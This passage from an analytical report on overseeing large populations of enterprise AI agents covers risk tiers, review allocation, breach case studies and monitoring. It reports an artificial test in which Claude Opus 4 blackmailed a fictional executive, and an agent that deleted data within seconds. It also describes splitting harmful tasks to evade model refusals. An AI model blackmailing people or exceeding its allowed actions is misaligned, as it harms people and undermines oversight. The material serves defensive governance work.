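### Why separate checks are not enough

The problem is older than language models. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, credit McCullough with showing that two systems judged secure can form an insecure one when connected, and they prove a similar result for agents. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) makes the same point about skills, the add-ons that give an agent new abilities. Every skill in a safe combination is safe, but safe skills can form an unsafe combination. Checking each skill separately therefore misses the abilities that arise only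 from the combination.

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, reduces the problem to a forbidden capability and two others that make it possible only when both are present. For example, one agent might be able to add suppliers to the payment system, while another can approve payments to suppliers already on the list. Together they can pay a supplier that doesn't exist. To prevent this, companies have long given these jobs to different people, but the separation gives no protection if one agent does whatever the other asks.

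Spera's method starts with everything a group of agents can do, adds whatever those abilities jointly make possible, and repeats until nothing new appears. The group is unsafe if the result includes anything forbidden. The computation is fast, but someone must first list which abilities combine to produce which others. That list seems hard to complete for an agent that can run code.

Spera found joint requirements of this kind in 42.6% of 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks. Most are presumably harmless, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight, so the figure doesn't measure how common dangerous combinations are.

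Models' refusals may offer little protection when a harmful task is split among agents. Franco and Gershenson cite an experiment in which Kothamasu and colleagues gave models harmful tasks, either whole or split into harmless-looking parts sent to separate sessions. The models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 16.6% of the split ones. An agent that receives only one part has little reason to refuse.

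Franco and Gershenson also prove that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will run a dangerous program. If the agent's memory and running time have fixed limits, an algorithm can decide this, but it may take impractically long. These are worst-case results, and an organisation can still check a small, fixed group of agents with a few narrow tools, which is a good reason to keep groups small.

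### Borrowed access

Agents often act with someone else's permissions. Obsidian Security's *800+ risky agents per organization. Here are three steps to secure them* describes agents that inherit their builder's permissions and are then shared with colleagues who have fewer. If a finance manager shares such an agent with 200 people, any of them can ask it for figures they couldn't open themselves, even though the agent's permissions haven't changed. Microsoft's question of whether an agent acts as its user or as its maker would reveal this.

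Obsidian Security also reports that agents have an average of 43 permissions and use four. The company sells products for this problem and doesn't describe its sample. Still, it is plausible that agents have more permissions than they use, since builders have little reason to remove access that causes them no trouble.

Many AI tools get access through OAuth, a standard that lets one online service act in another without having the user's password. The service receives a token, and anybody who steals the token can generally do whatever the user allowed the service to do. Attackers used stolen tokens in two large breaches.

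### Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026

Vercel hosts websites and applications for other companies. According to Vercel (2026), the breach began at Context.ai, which makes an AI tool that a Vercel employee used. The attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and from there reached internal systems. The attacker then read the environment variables of a limited number of customers. These variables are settings that customers store for their applications.

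Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) explains how the tool got this access. The company's AI Office Suite helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and could let AI agents act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. An intruder in Context.ai's cloud systems probably stole some users' tokens in March. Context.ai adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee grant such broad access. The two companies' accounts are consistent, though each has an interest in stressing the other's part.

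The tool probably had no tier at Vercel, because the company had not bought it and may not have known about it. If the employee had registered it by purpose, as an aid for making slides, most schemes would have rated it low-risk. If software had checked its actual permissions, the tool would almost certainly have been in the high tier. This case therefore supports triage by access, provided the records are accurate.

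The data labels also failed. Customers had not marked the stolen variables "sensitive", but Vercel warned that they could include database passwords and signing keys. A scheme that relied on that label would have given a low data sensitivity score to an agent with access to them.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, which found that an attacker had access to the GitHub account of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025 and downloaded code from it. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other systems.

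Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that from 8 to 18 August, the attacker used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and access keys. Stolen tokens for Drift's email connection also opened a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

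Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, was one of hundreds of victims. It used Drift to let website visitors contact it, but the chatbot's Salesforce credential also gave access to the text of customers' support cases, which the attacker copied in just over three minutes. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in that text, because customers sometimes paste them into support requests. Data stolen from one company can therefore give an attacker access to others. Cloudflare replaced all the tokens and found no suspicious use of them.

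Drift's tier would have depended on the triage scheme. It talked to the public, so a rule based on external reach would probably have put it in the high tier, as would a scan of its Salesforce permissions. But Narayanan and Nagaraj's formula puts it in the lowest tier, with a score of 10.4 (for impact 3, autonomy 5, one external reading tool and one reversible writing tool).

A careful review at Cloudflare could have limited the loss by restricting what the credential gave access to and where it could be used, though it could not have revealed an intruder in Salesloft's code. Clari/Salesloft told customers that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses, and Salesloft's list of malicious addresses includes the ones Cloudflare recorded for the attacker. A rule that accepted the credential only from Drift's own addresses would probably have stopped the attacker's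 logins.

The companies did not report that an AI model misbehaved in either breach. A simple calendar app with the same tokens would have been just as useful to the attackers. But AI tools give employees more reason to grant broad access, because an agent that can act in every application is more helpful than an agent limited to one.

### Shared causes

Agents can also be dangerous together without exchanging anything. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1% chance of failing in a given year. The expected number of failures is one, whether the agents fail independently or all fail from a single fault in the model they share. The possible outcomes are very different:

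| | Independent failures | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 0.1% |
| Chance of ten or more | About 1 in 9 million | 0.1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | Practically zero | 0.1% |

A score per agent can't register this, because each agent's chance of failure and potential damage are the same in both columns. The difference is in the correlation between agents. With N agents, a failure probability p and a correlation ρ between any two agents' failures, the variance of the number of failures is

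N × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

Among 1,000 agents, a correlation of 0.01 between any two agents' failures makes the variance in the number of failures about 11 times what it would be if the agents failed independently. A single agent's record can't show this correlation because it describes pairs of agents.

Correlation usually matters even to an organisation that cares only about average losses, because many simultaneous failures tend to cost more than the same number spread over time. If one agent stops, a colleague can do its work for a day, but if all 1,000 stop at once, nobody can take over. Suppose a single failure costs $10,000 and the simultaneous failure of all 1,000 costs $50 million. The expected loss is then about $10,000 a year with independent failures and $50,000 with a shared fault. If every failure cost the same amount, the expected loss would be the same in both columns.

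The organisation will also find it hard to learn from experience, because a population with a shared fault goes 999 years in 1,000 without any failure. The more dangerous population will therefore usually have had fewer failures.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes using one base model for every agent as the status quo. It warns that a single malicious prompt or unusual case can then trigger all the agents at once, and that their agreement can look like reliability. If two agents each miss 1% of errors independently, both miss the same error once in 10,000 cases. If they share a blind spot, both can miss it as often as once in 100, and the second agent then catches nothing that the first missed.

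Moving every agent to the best-behaved model lowers the average risk but increases the risk of a simultaneous failure. It could still be the right choice, because using several models costs more and requires more testing. A thousand agents on one model also won't usually all fail together, because they do different jobs and receive different inputs. But agents share things other than the model. In the Drift breach, hundreds of customers depended on tokens held in one place, and each could see only its own chatbot.

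### Giving a group the tier of its riskiest member

In ARC, Liu and colleagues give a multi-agent system the highest tier of any of its members, reasoning that a high-risk agent can easily pass its effects on to a low-risk one. They leave a fuller treatment of such systems to future work.

This rule is useful when a low-tier agent works with a high-tier one, but it misses danger that arises only from the combination. ARC's typical transaction agent is medium-tier, and so is an agent that edits supplier records if none of its scores exceeds 2. The pair would stay in the medium tier, although together they could pay a fictitious supplier.

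The rule also makes the high tier much larger as groups grow. If 2% of agents are high-tier and groups form at random, the chance that a group of k agents contains at least one is 1 − 0.98^k. For 100,000 agents at four hours a review:

| Agents in each group | Share of agents in the high tier | Person-years of review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4 |
| 10 | 18% | 41 |
| 100 | 87% | 193 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 222 |

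Real groups are not random, and the growth is much slower if high-tier agents mostly work with each other. But Liu and colleagues don't define where one multi-agent system ends and the next begins. If two agents belong to the same system whenever they can message each other, a company whose agents all use the same chat service has a single system, and every agent is in the high tier.

### Passing failures along a graph

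Narayanan and Nagaraj represent the inventory as a graph. An arrow runs from one agent to another if the second uses the first one's output or calls it as a tool. When an agent fails its behavioural test, every agent downstream of it gets a penalty:

composite score = own score + 15 × (failed agents upstream) + 5 × (blocked agents upstream)

The penalty only measures severity. A separate rule blocks any agent that has a failed agent anywhere upstream, without changing the blocked agent's tier. For example, a reporting formatter with a score of 4.8 has one failed and two blocked agents upstream, so its composite score is 4.8 + 15 + 10 = 29.8. That is above the threshold for the high tier, but the formatter stays in the lowest tier and stops running.

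This is a sensible way to contain a known failure. If an agent that supplies market data fails, the agents that use its figures should probably stop too. But risk scores don't spread between linked agents until one of them fails. If the salary agent and the email agent both pass their tests, the link between them adds nothing to either score.

The only evaluation is a simulation with 17 invented agents and 15 arrows. Narayanan and Nagaraj made the trade-execution agent fail, which blocked six others and left ten running. This confirms that the program follows the rule, which defines every agent downstream of a failure as blocked. Going by the arrows, the failures of the other three agents at the top would have blocked three or four agents each, so the simulation used the worst of the four. Narayanan and Nagaraj also added artificial drift to the reasoning of the failed agent and the six blocked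 ones, so they assumed that trouble spreads along the arrows and did not test whether it does.

The results depend heavily on how sparse the graph is. The simulated agents have fewer than one arrow each on average. In a large random network with half an arrow per agent, a failure blocks about one other agent on average. With two arrows per agent, a failure has about an 80% chance of blocking about 80% of the population. If most agents can message most others, and each link counts as an arrow, a failure anywhere blocks nearly all the others.

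False alarms would make this unworkable. If one agent in 10,000 wrongly fails a test each day, a population of 100,000 has ten false failures a day, and any of them could stop most of the company's agents. An attacker could do the same by making one unimportant agent fail.

The method also requires a graph without loops, but two agents that answer each other's messages form a loop. Narayanan and Nagaraj remove it by treating each round of the exchange as a separate copy of the agents, up to a fixed limit. This works in theory, and software can handle the larger graph. A more serious problem is that the graph's arrows come from declared dependencies, so when an agent creates a link by writing to a colleague's agent, the graph omits that link until somebody declares it.

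Shared causes fit into the graph more easily. If the company added the model, the platform and any shared credentials as separate points, a fault in one would correctly reach every agent that depends on it. In a company with a single model, however, the scheme's rule for new model versions would suspend every agent at once. This is cautious, but it would create strong pressure to skip the tests.

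### Cutting the connections

Both repairs work fairly well in small groups but fail when nearly every agent can reach every other. An organisation whose agents are this connected must either put nearly all of them in the high tier, which defeats the purpose of triage, or remove connections until the groups are small again.

Removing links between agents can help a great deal. If 100,000 agents can all message each other, they form about 5 billion pairs, but in separate groups of ten they form only 450,000. To stop completed paths, the organisation only has to control the routes from agents that read sensitive data to agents that can write outside. With 50 outward-facing agents, it could put a checkpoint in front of each and ignore most of the traffic among the rest. The checkpoint might accept only fixed fields, such as an order number and a delivery date, because free text could contain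 sensitive data.

Payment approvals need a different rule because the harmful step may involve no sensitive data. The company has to list the combinations of actions it forbids and make sure no connected group of agents can perform every action in one. It will probably list the obvious combinations, such as adding a supplier and paying it, but miss some others.

These limits make agents less useful by restricting their ability to ask each other for help. Information may also get around the limits, because a person can copy text from one agent to another, and two agents in separate groups may read the same folder. Separation also doesn't prevent failures with a shared cause. Agents that run on the same model can fail on the same day even if they have never exchanged a message.

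## Ways of spending scrutiny across the whole population

Separating agents limits what they can do together, but an organisation still has to choose which ones to review. In the example with 100,000 agents, reviewers have time for 2,000 reviews. Of the 50 dangerous agents, 27 are in the high tier and 23 in the low tier. Assume for now that reviewing a dangerous agent always reveals the danger.

If all the reviews go to the high tier, reviewers find 27 dangerous agents and nobody ever examines the other 23. If the organisation instead moves 400 of those reviews from random high-tier agents to random low-tier ones, reviewers find about 22 dangerous agents, of which only 0.1 on average are in the low tier. The organisation finds over five fewer dangerous agents in exchange for a 9% chance of finding one in the low tier.

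Over a single round, triage works much better. But if the high-tier agents don't change after their review, reviewing them again finds nothing, and the other 23 are still running.

### Press's square-root rule

A result about police and airport searches seems to recommend almost the opposite of triage. In *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors* (2009), William Press considered a population with one rare offender, where the searchers know each person's probability of being the offender but keep no record of whom they have already searched. To find the offender in the fewest searches on average, they should pick people in proportion to the square root of that probability. If one person is 100 times as likely as another to be the offender, they should search that person only ten times as often.

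For agents, let p_i be the probability that agent i is the dangerous one, and q_i the probability that any given review picks agent i. If agent i is the dangerous one, reviewers reach it after 1/q_i reviews on average. Averaging over all agents gives

expected number of reviews = Σ p_i / q_i

The q_i must add up to 1, so raising one means lowering another. A small increase in q_i shortens the search by p_i / q_i² per unit of increase. At the best allocation this rate is the same for every agent, since otherwise shifting some probability from one agent to another would shorten the search. So q_i² is proportional to p_i, and q_i is proportional to √p_i.

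If reviewers instead pick agents in proportion to p_i itself, every term in the sum equals 1, and the search takes as many reviews as there are agents, the same as picking uniformly at random. The risk estimates don't help because reviewers keep returning to the same suspicious but harmless agents. Graduate Descent's *Sqrt-biased sampling* adds that the square-root rule also holds when there are several targets to find.

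In the example, a high-tier agent is about 58 times as likely to be dangerous as a low-tier one, so the rule makes reviewers 7.6 times as likely to pick it. But the low tier has 49 times as many agents, so only 13% of the reviews go to the high tier. The last column below assumes that reviewers keep no record and continue for as long as it takes.

| Where the 2,000 reviews go | Reviews in the high tier | Dangerous agents found | Average reviews to reach a given dangerous agent |
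|---|---|---|---|
| High tier only | 2,000 | 27 | Never reaches 23 of the 50 |
| 400 to random low-tier agents | 1,600 | 22 | 227,000 |
| In proportion to risk | 1,080 | 15 | 100,000 |
| In proportion to the square root of risk | 268 | 4 | 60,000 |
| Random choice from all agents | 40 | 1 | 100,000 |

In one round, the square-root rule finds four dangerous agents and triage finds 27. The square-root rule is still the best in the last column, because that column measures what Press minimises, the time to discovery however long the search lasts. At 2,000 reviews a year, 60,000 reviews would take 30 years, and few organisations will still be running the same agents by then.

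The assumption that reviewers keep no record is also wrong for a company with a registry, which can mark each agent as reviewed. Press compares the square-root rule with a search that keeps such a record, in which an "omnipotent authoritarian" screens everyone once, in order of risk. In the example, that search reaches a dangerous agent after 24,000 reviews on average. Screening citizens this way may be intolerable, but nobody will object to an employer screening its software this way.

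Imperfect reviews strengthen the case for reviewing agents more than once. If reviewers recognise a dangerous agent with probability s, the best number of reviews for each agent is proportional to √(p/s), so agents whose danger is harder to see get more reviews. With recognition rates of 90% in the high tier and 50% in the low tier, the high tier's share of reviews falls from 13% to 10%. Press also finds that imperfect recognition narrows the gap between the two searches, because even the authoritarian search has to screen people more than once.

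Agents also keep changing, so a tick in the registry goes out of date. Suppose that agents turn dangerous at random times, at rates proportional to the risks in the example, and stay dangerous for a year unless a review catches them. Each extra review of the same agent within a year then prevents less than the one before. A low-tier review becomes worthwhile only once reviewers examine every high-tier agent about 7.6 times a year, which takes about 15,000 reviews. This is the square root again, since 7.6 is the square root of 58, but it matters only to an organisation with a much larger budget. If the only aim is to find dangerous agents and the risk estimates are right, an organisation with 2,000 reviews should spend them all on the high tier.

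### What random reviews can show

Random reviews of the low tier are useful mainly because they test the risk estimates. Reviewers who examine only high-tier agents cannot discover errors in the other agents' scores. Known incidents are a poor substitute for random reviews because people look harder for problems in the high tier.

Random reviews that find nothing can still miss a small share of dangerous agents. If a share r of low-tier agents is dangerous, the chance that n random reviews all come back clean is (1 − r)^n, or about e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. After n clean reviews, the organisation can therefore be 95% confident only that r is below about 3/n.

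For 400 reviews the bound is 0.75%, which would still allow 735 dangerous agents in the low tier. Lowering the bound to the example's true rate of 0.023% would take about 12,800 clean reviews, more than six years of the whole budget. Four hundred reviews also can't distinguish a good low tier from a mediocre one, because they all come back clean 96% of the time if the tier contains ten dangerous agents and 85% of the time if it contains 40.

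Random reviews are much better at measuring common faults than at finding rare ones. If 15% of low-tier records are wrong, 400 random reviews will usually estimate that share to within 3.5 percentage points. If a bad default setting affects 1% of low-tier agents, the same 400 reviews have a 98% chance of including at least one. Reviewers should therefore record every wrong permission, missing log and undeclared tool they find, even when the agent is harmless.

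The organisation can also get this information while missing far fewer than five additional dangerous agents, by taking the 400 reviews from the bottom of the high tier rather than from the whole tier. If only one in 1,000 of the lowest-ranked agents in that tier is dangerous, skipping 400 of them misses 0.4 dangerous agents on average. This requires a score that ranks agents within the tier, which several published schemes lack.

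### Random tax audits as a precedent

Tax authorities have combined targeted and random audits for decades. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) scores tax returns and directs most of its ordinary audits at those that look likely to be wrong. Its National Research Program audits a random sample, including returns that look unremarkable. The IRS uses the results to estimate how much tax goes unpaid and to update the scoring formula. Without the random sample, it could update the formula only with data from returns it had already found suspicious.

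Peter Henderson and colleagues, working with the IRS, studied how to merge the two programmes. In this kind of design, every return has a known chance of selection, which is higher for riskier returns, and analysts weight each result by the inverse of that chance. This keeps the estimate for the whole population unbiased even though most audits go to suspicious returns. Their method found about as much unpaid tax as the alternatives they tested.

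An organisation could weight its agent reviews in the same way. If it reviews 400 of its 98,000 low-tier agents a year, each reviewed agent represents 245. The estimated number of dangerous low-tier agents would be right on average, but it would be zero in about nine years out of ten and usually 245 in the other. Tax errors are common enough for a few thousand random audits to give a usable figure. Serious danger in agents is probably too rare for this, so the method is better suited to estimating wrong records and excess permissions.

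Dayos, a Singapore company that automates office software, already runs a small version of such an audit. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Dayos sorts IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically check each step. Requests in the lowest tier, 60% of the total, run without an engineer, but a reviewer audits a cross-section of them every two weeks. The framework doesn't give the size of the cross-section or the results of the audits.

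Dayos considers everything in this tier fully reversible, including password resets and access requests. That seems optimistic, because an engineer can withdraw access granted to the wrong person but can't take back information that person has already read.

### Controls that every agent gets

Reviewers will never reach most low-tier agents, so the organisation needs protection that doesn't depend on review. A platform can give every agent narrow credentials, limit its outbound connections, log its activity and provide an off switch, whatever its tier.

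The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies recommend credentials that expire when a job ends, instead of permanent keys. They also advise organisations to deny access to any agent not in a trusted registry. This could help a great deal with unregistered agents, because they would lose access to every system that checks the registry, giving their builders a good reason to register them.

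The payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has unusually narrow credentials. According to IMDA, the human resources director authorises each monthly run separately, listing the employee records the agent may use and capping the total transfer. Salaries and bank details stay inside secure hardware and the agent sees only reference codes, so it has no salaries to leak. It could still cause a wrong payment below the cap.

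Clinton recommends limiting outbound connections to a list of permitted destinations, enforced by a proxy that the agent's environment cannot reconfigure or bypass. An attacker who hijacks the agent then cannot send data to a destination off the list, though data can still leave through a permitted service such as email. Clinton calls this control the strongest against prompt injection, which is plausible, but it does little about the accidents that make up most of the reported harm.

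An off switch needs more than one setting, because managers will hesitate to stop 100,000 agents over one fault. In Anthropic's Cowork product, an administrator can disconnect every user's agents from other systems at once, including sessions in progress, or just disable write access to one system. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the PocketOS agent finished its deletions within seconds, before anyone could have stopped it.

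Written instructions are a poor substitute for these controls. Zorz cites a deliberately artificial test by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in 96% of runs. Adding three rules to its instructions reduced this to 37%, a large improvement but still far from reliable. IMDA also prefers blocking a tool to telling an agent not to use it.

Some experimental evidence supports removing hazards from an agent's surroundings. In Wang and colleagues' reconstructed incidents, models hardly ever repeated the original mistake once the hazard was gone. But they already knew which hazard to remove, and a platform team has to guess.

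Minimum controls are probably still worth the effort. Suppose engineers need 1,000 hours to tighten the default settings for all agents. Reviewers could use the same time for 250 high-tier reviews and find 3.4 dangerous agents. Tightening the settings is the better use of the time if it makes more than 15% of the 23 dangerous low-tier agents harmless, even without counting any benefit in the high tier.

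Narrow access makes agents less useful for as long as it applies. Stability Solutions, another company in IMDA's framework, gives its internal agents as much information as possible so that they can coordinate its teams. For example, when engineers plan an upgrade, the agents warn them about a marketing campaign planned for the same day. Narrow access would prevent some of this coordination. Builders will request exceptions where they can, and each exception weakens the minimum.

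### Automated checks of behaviour

Software can monitor every session, which human reviewers cannot. It checks an agent's actions against fixed rules or the agent's usual pattern, and sends unusual sessions to a person. A low-tier agent can then be flagged for what it does, even if its record looks harmless. IMDA suggests alerts for attempted unauthorised access and repeated failed tool calls. The six agencies would also let software automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

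*Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) applies the idea to individual tasks on a business platform. Each task starts in light, standard or full mode. If an agent in light mode chooses a tool that changes data, the task moves to a stricter mode, and the agent cannot move it back. In full mode, one model reviews the plan beforehand and another checks the result. About 55% of tasks use light mode and 15% need full mode. Pan and Hou report that this is as safe as using full mode for everything, with 58% lower model costs and 47% less delay.

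These are the developers' own figures. Their published rule also seems to contain a mistake. It assigns any task that changes data to standard mode, however high its risk score, so a mass deletion across many branches of a business would not start in full mode, although the rest of the paper makes clear that it should.

Their score includes the failure rate of similar tasks over the previous 30 days, so a task's score rises after similar tasks fail, even though the weights stay fixed. This input is worth copying, and none of the schemes described earlier for scoring whole agents has one like it.

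Behaviour checks are subject to the same base rates as any other screen. Suppose low-tier agents run 50,000 sessions a day, 250 working days a year, and each of the 23 dangerous agents reveals itself in one session. A check that catches 80% of those sessions and wrongly flags one harmless session in 1,000 produces 18 real alarms a year and 12,500 false ones. At 15 minutes each, the alarms take about 3,100 hours to review. In that time, reviewers could complete 780 high-tier reviews and find ten or eleven dangerous agents, so the check is the better use of their time. If the check wrongly flagged one harmless session in 100, however, the alarms would take 31,000 hours, nearly four times the whole review budget.

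Existing tools may flag far more than that. At the 3.2% rate that Pluto Security reported for sessions without code or automations, 50,000 sessions would produce 1,600 flags a day, enough to occupy 50 people. Reviewing only critical alerts would reduce the number, but not all of those are real either. On 47% of the machines with a critical alert, an agent had deleted a folder and its contents, which programmers often do on purpose. Pluto treats these alerts as unconfirmed.

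An alarm is also less useful than a problem found in review, because it often comes during the harmful action or just after it. Checks work best when they can hold an action until somebody approves it, as Pan and Hou's system does for riskier tool calls. False alarms then delay work as well as taking up reviewers' time.

The people who answer alarms need checking too. IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject an agent's action and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate may mean that they approve everything without looking, but when danger is this rare, a perfectly attentive person would also approve nearly everything. Response times are slightly more informative, and planted test cases, which Hsu and colleagues propose, are better than either.

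### When to assess an agent again

A review covers an agent only as it was on the day of the review. IMDA asks organisations to define which changes trigger a new review, because a change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. These triggers should include a new model, a new tool or permission, and a new connection to another agent.

The list should also include a rise in the number of agents that rely on this one. The six agencies imagine a procurement agent with broad access whose permissions the organisation checks only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a low-risk tool that the agent uses, and can approve payments without setting off an alert. The agent's permissions never changed, but its mistakes could do more damage than when it was approved.

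Reviewers could not keep up with all these triggers. At the rate assumed earlier, 2% of low-tier agents, or 1,960, gain access each month that belongs in the high tier. Reviewing them all would take almost a full year. Software therefore has to handle most changes by recalculating the tier, blocking the new permission until somebody approves it, and cancelling permissions that nobody has used for a while. Many builders who wanted extra access for a single job will not ask for it again.

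Changing an agent's model usually doesn't change its recalculated tier, so a model change should itself trigger the tests of common combinations described earlier. At the Singapore office of the accounting firm PwC, the team that built a report-writing system watches for model changes and manages the updates so users don't have to. This is sensible because users may notice only that the drafts read a little differently.

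Clinton warns that an organisation cannot govern agents with a risk register reviewed quarterly, because the agents change faster than people can document the new risks. Clinton suggests automating the updates, possibly with another agent, and sending each new score to someone who has the authority to accept the risk. If nobody has that authority, faster scoring only keeps the register current.

### What official guidance asks for

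CISA (2026) announced the six agencies' joint guidance on 1 May. Besides the controls above, the guidance recommends that a person approve high-impact actions and requests to delete logs before they go ahead. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions count as high-impact. The guidance also recommends that organisations widen access gradually and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

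The agencies propose classifying an agent's actions by likelihood, impact and reversibility. This is better than ranking agents by access alone, but the guidance has no method for estimating likelihood and no rule for dividing reviewers' time between agents. It also lists more than 100 recommended practices without ranking them, so an organisation with five reviewers has to decide which to prioritise.

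Singapore's framework, which IMDA updated in June 2026, describes continuous human oversight of every agent's work as impractical at scale. It recommends a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring, and regular audits of whether human approval still works. Its risk assessment separates impact from likelihood, and counts access to outside systems under both because this access exposes an agent to attack and lets it do more damage. Autonomy, task complexity and reliance on outside suppliers raise the likelihood. The listed factors do not include the model's own capability or propensity, although IMDA describes the list as non-exhaustive.

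The framework also describes how the drug company MSD, which has 75,000 employees, combines tiers with a limit that applies to all its suppliers. MSD uses five levels of autonomy to decide how heavy an agent's approval process should be. By default, it also confines agents built into purchased software to that supplier's own product, so an agent in the personnel system can't pass data to one in the sales system, even if both are in the lowest tier. MSD gives no incident figures from before or after the change, so the value of the restriction is still a matter of judgement.
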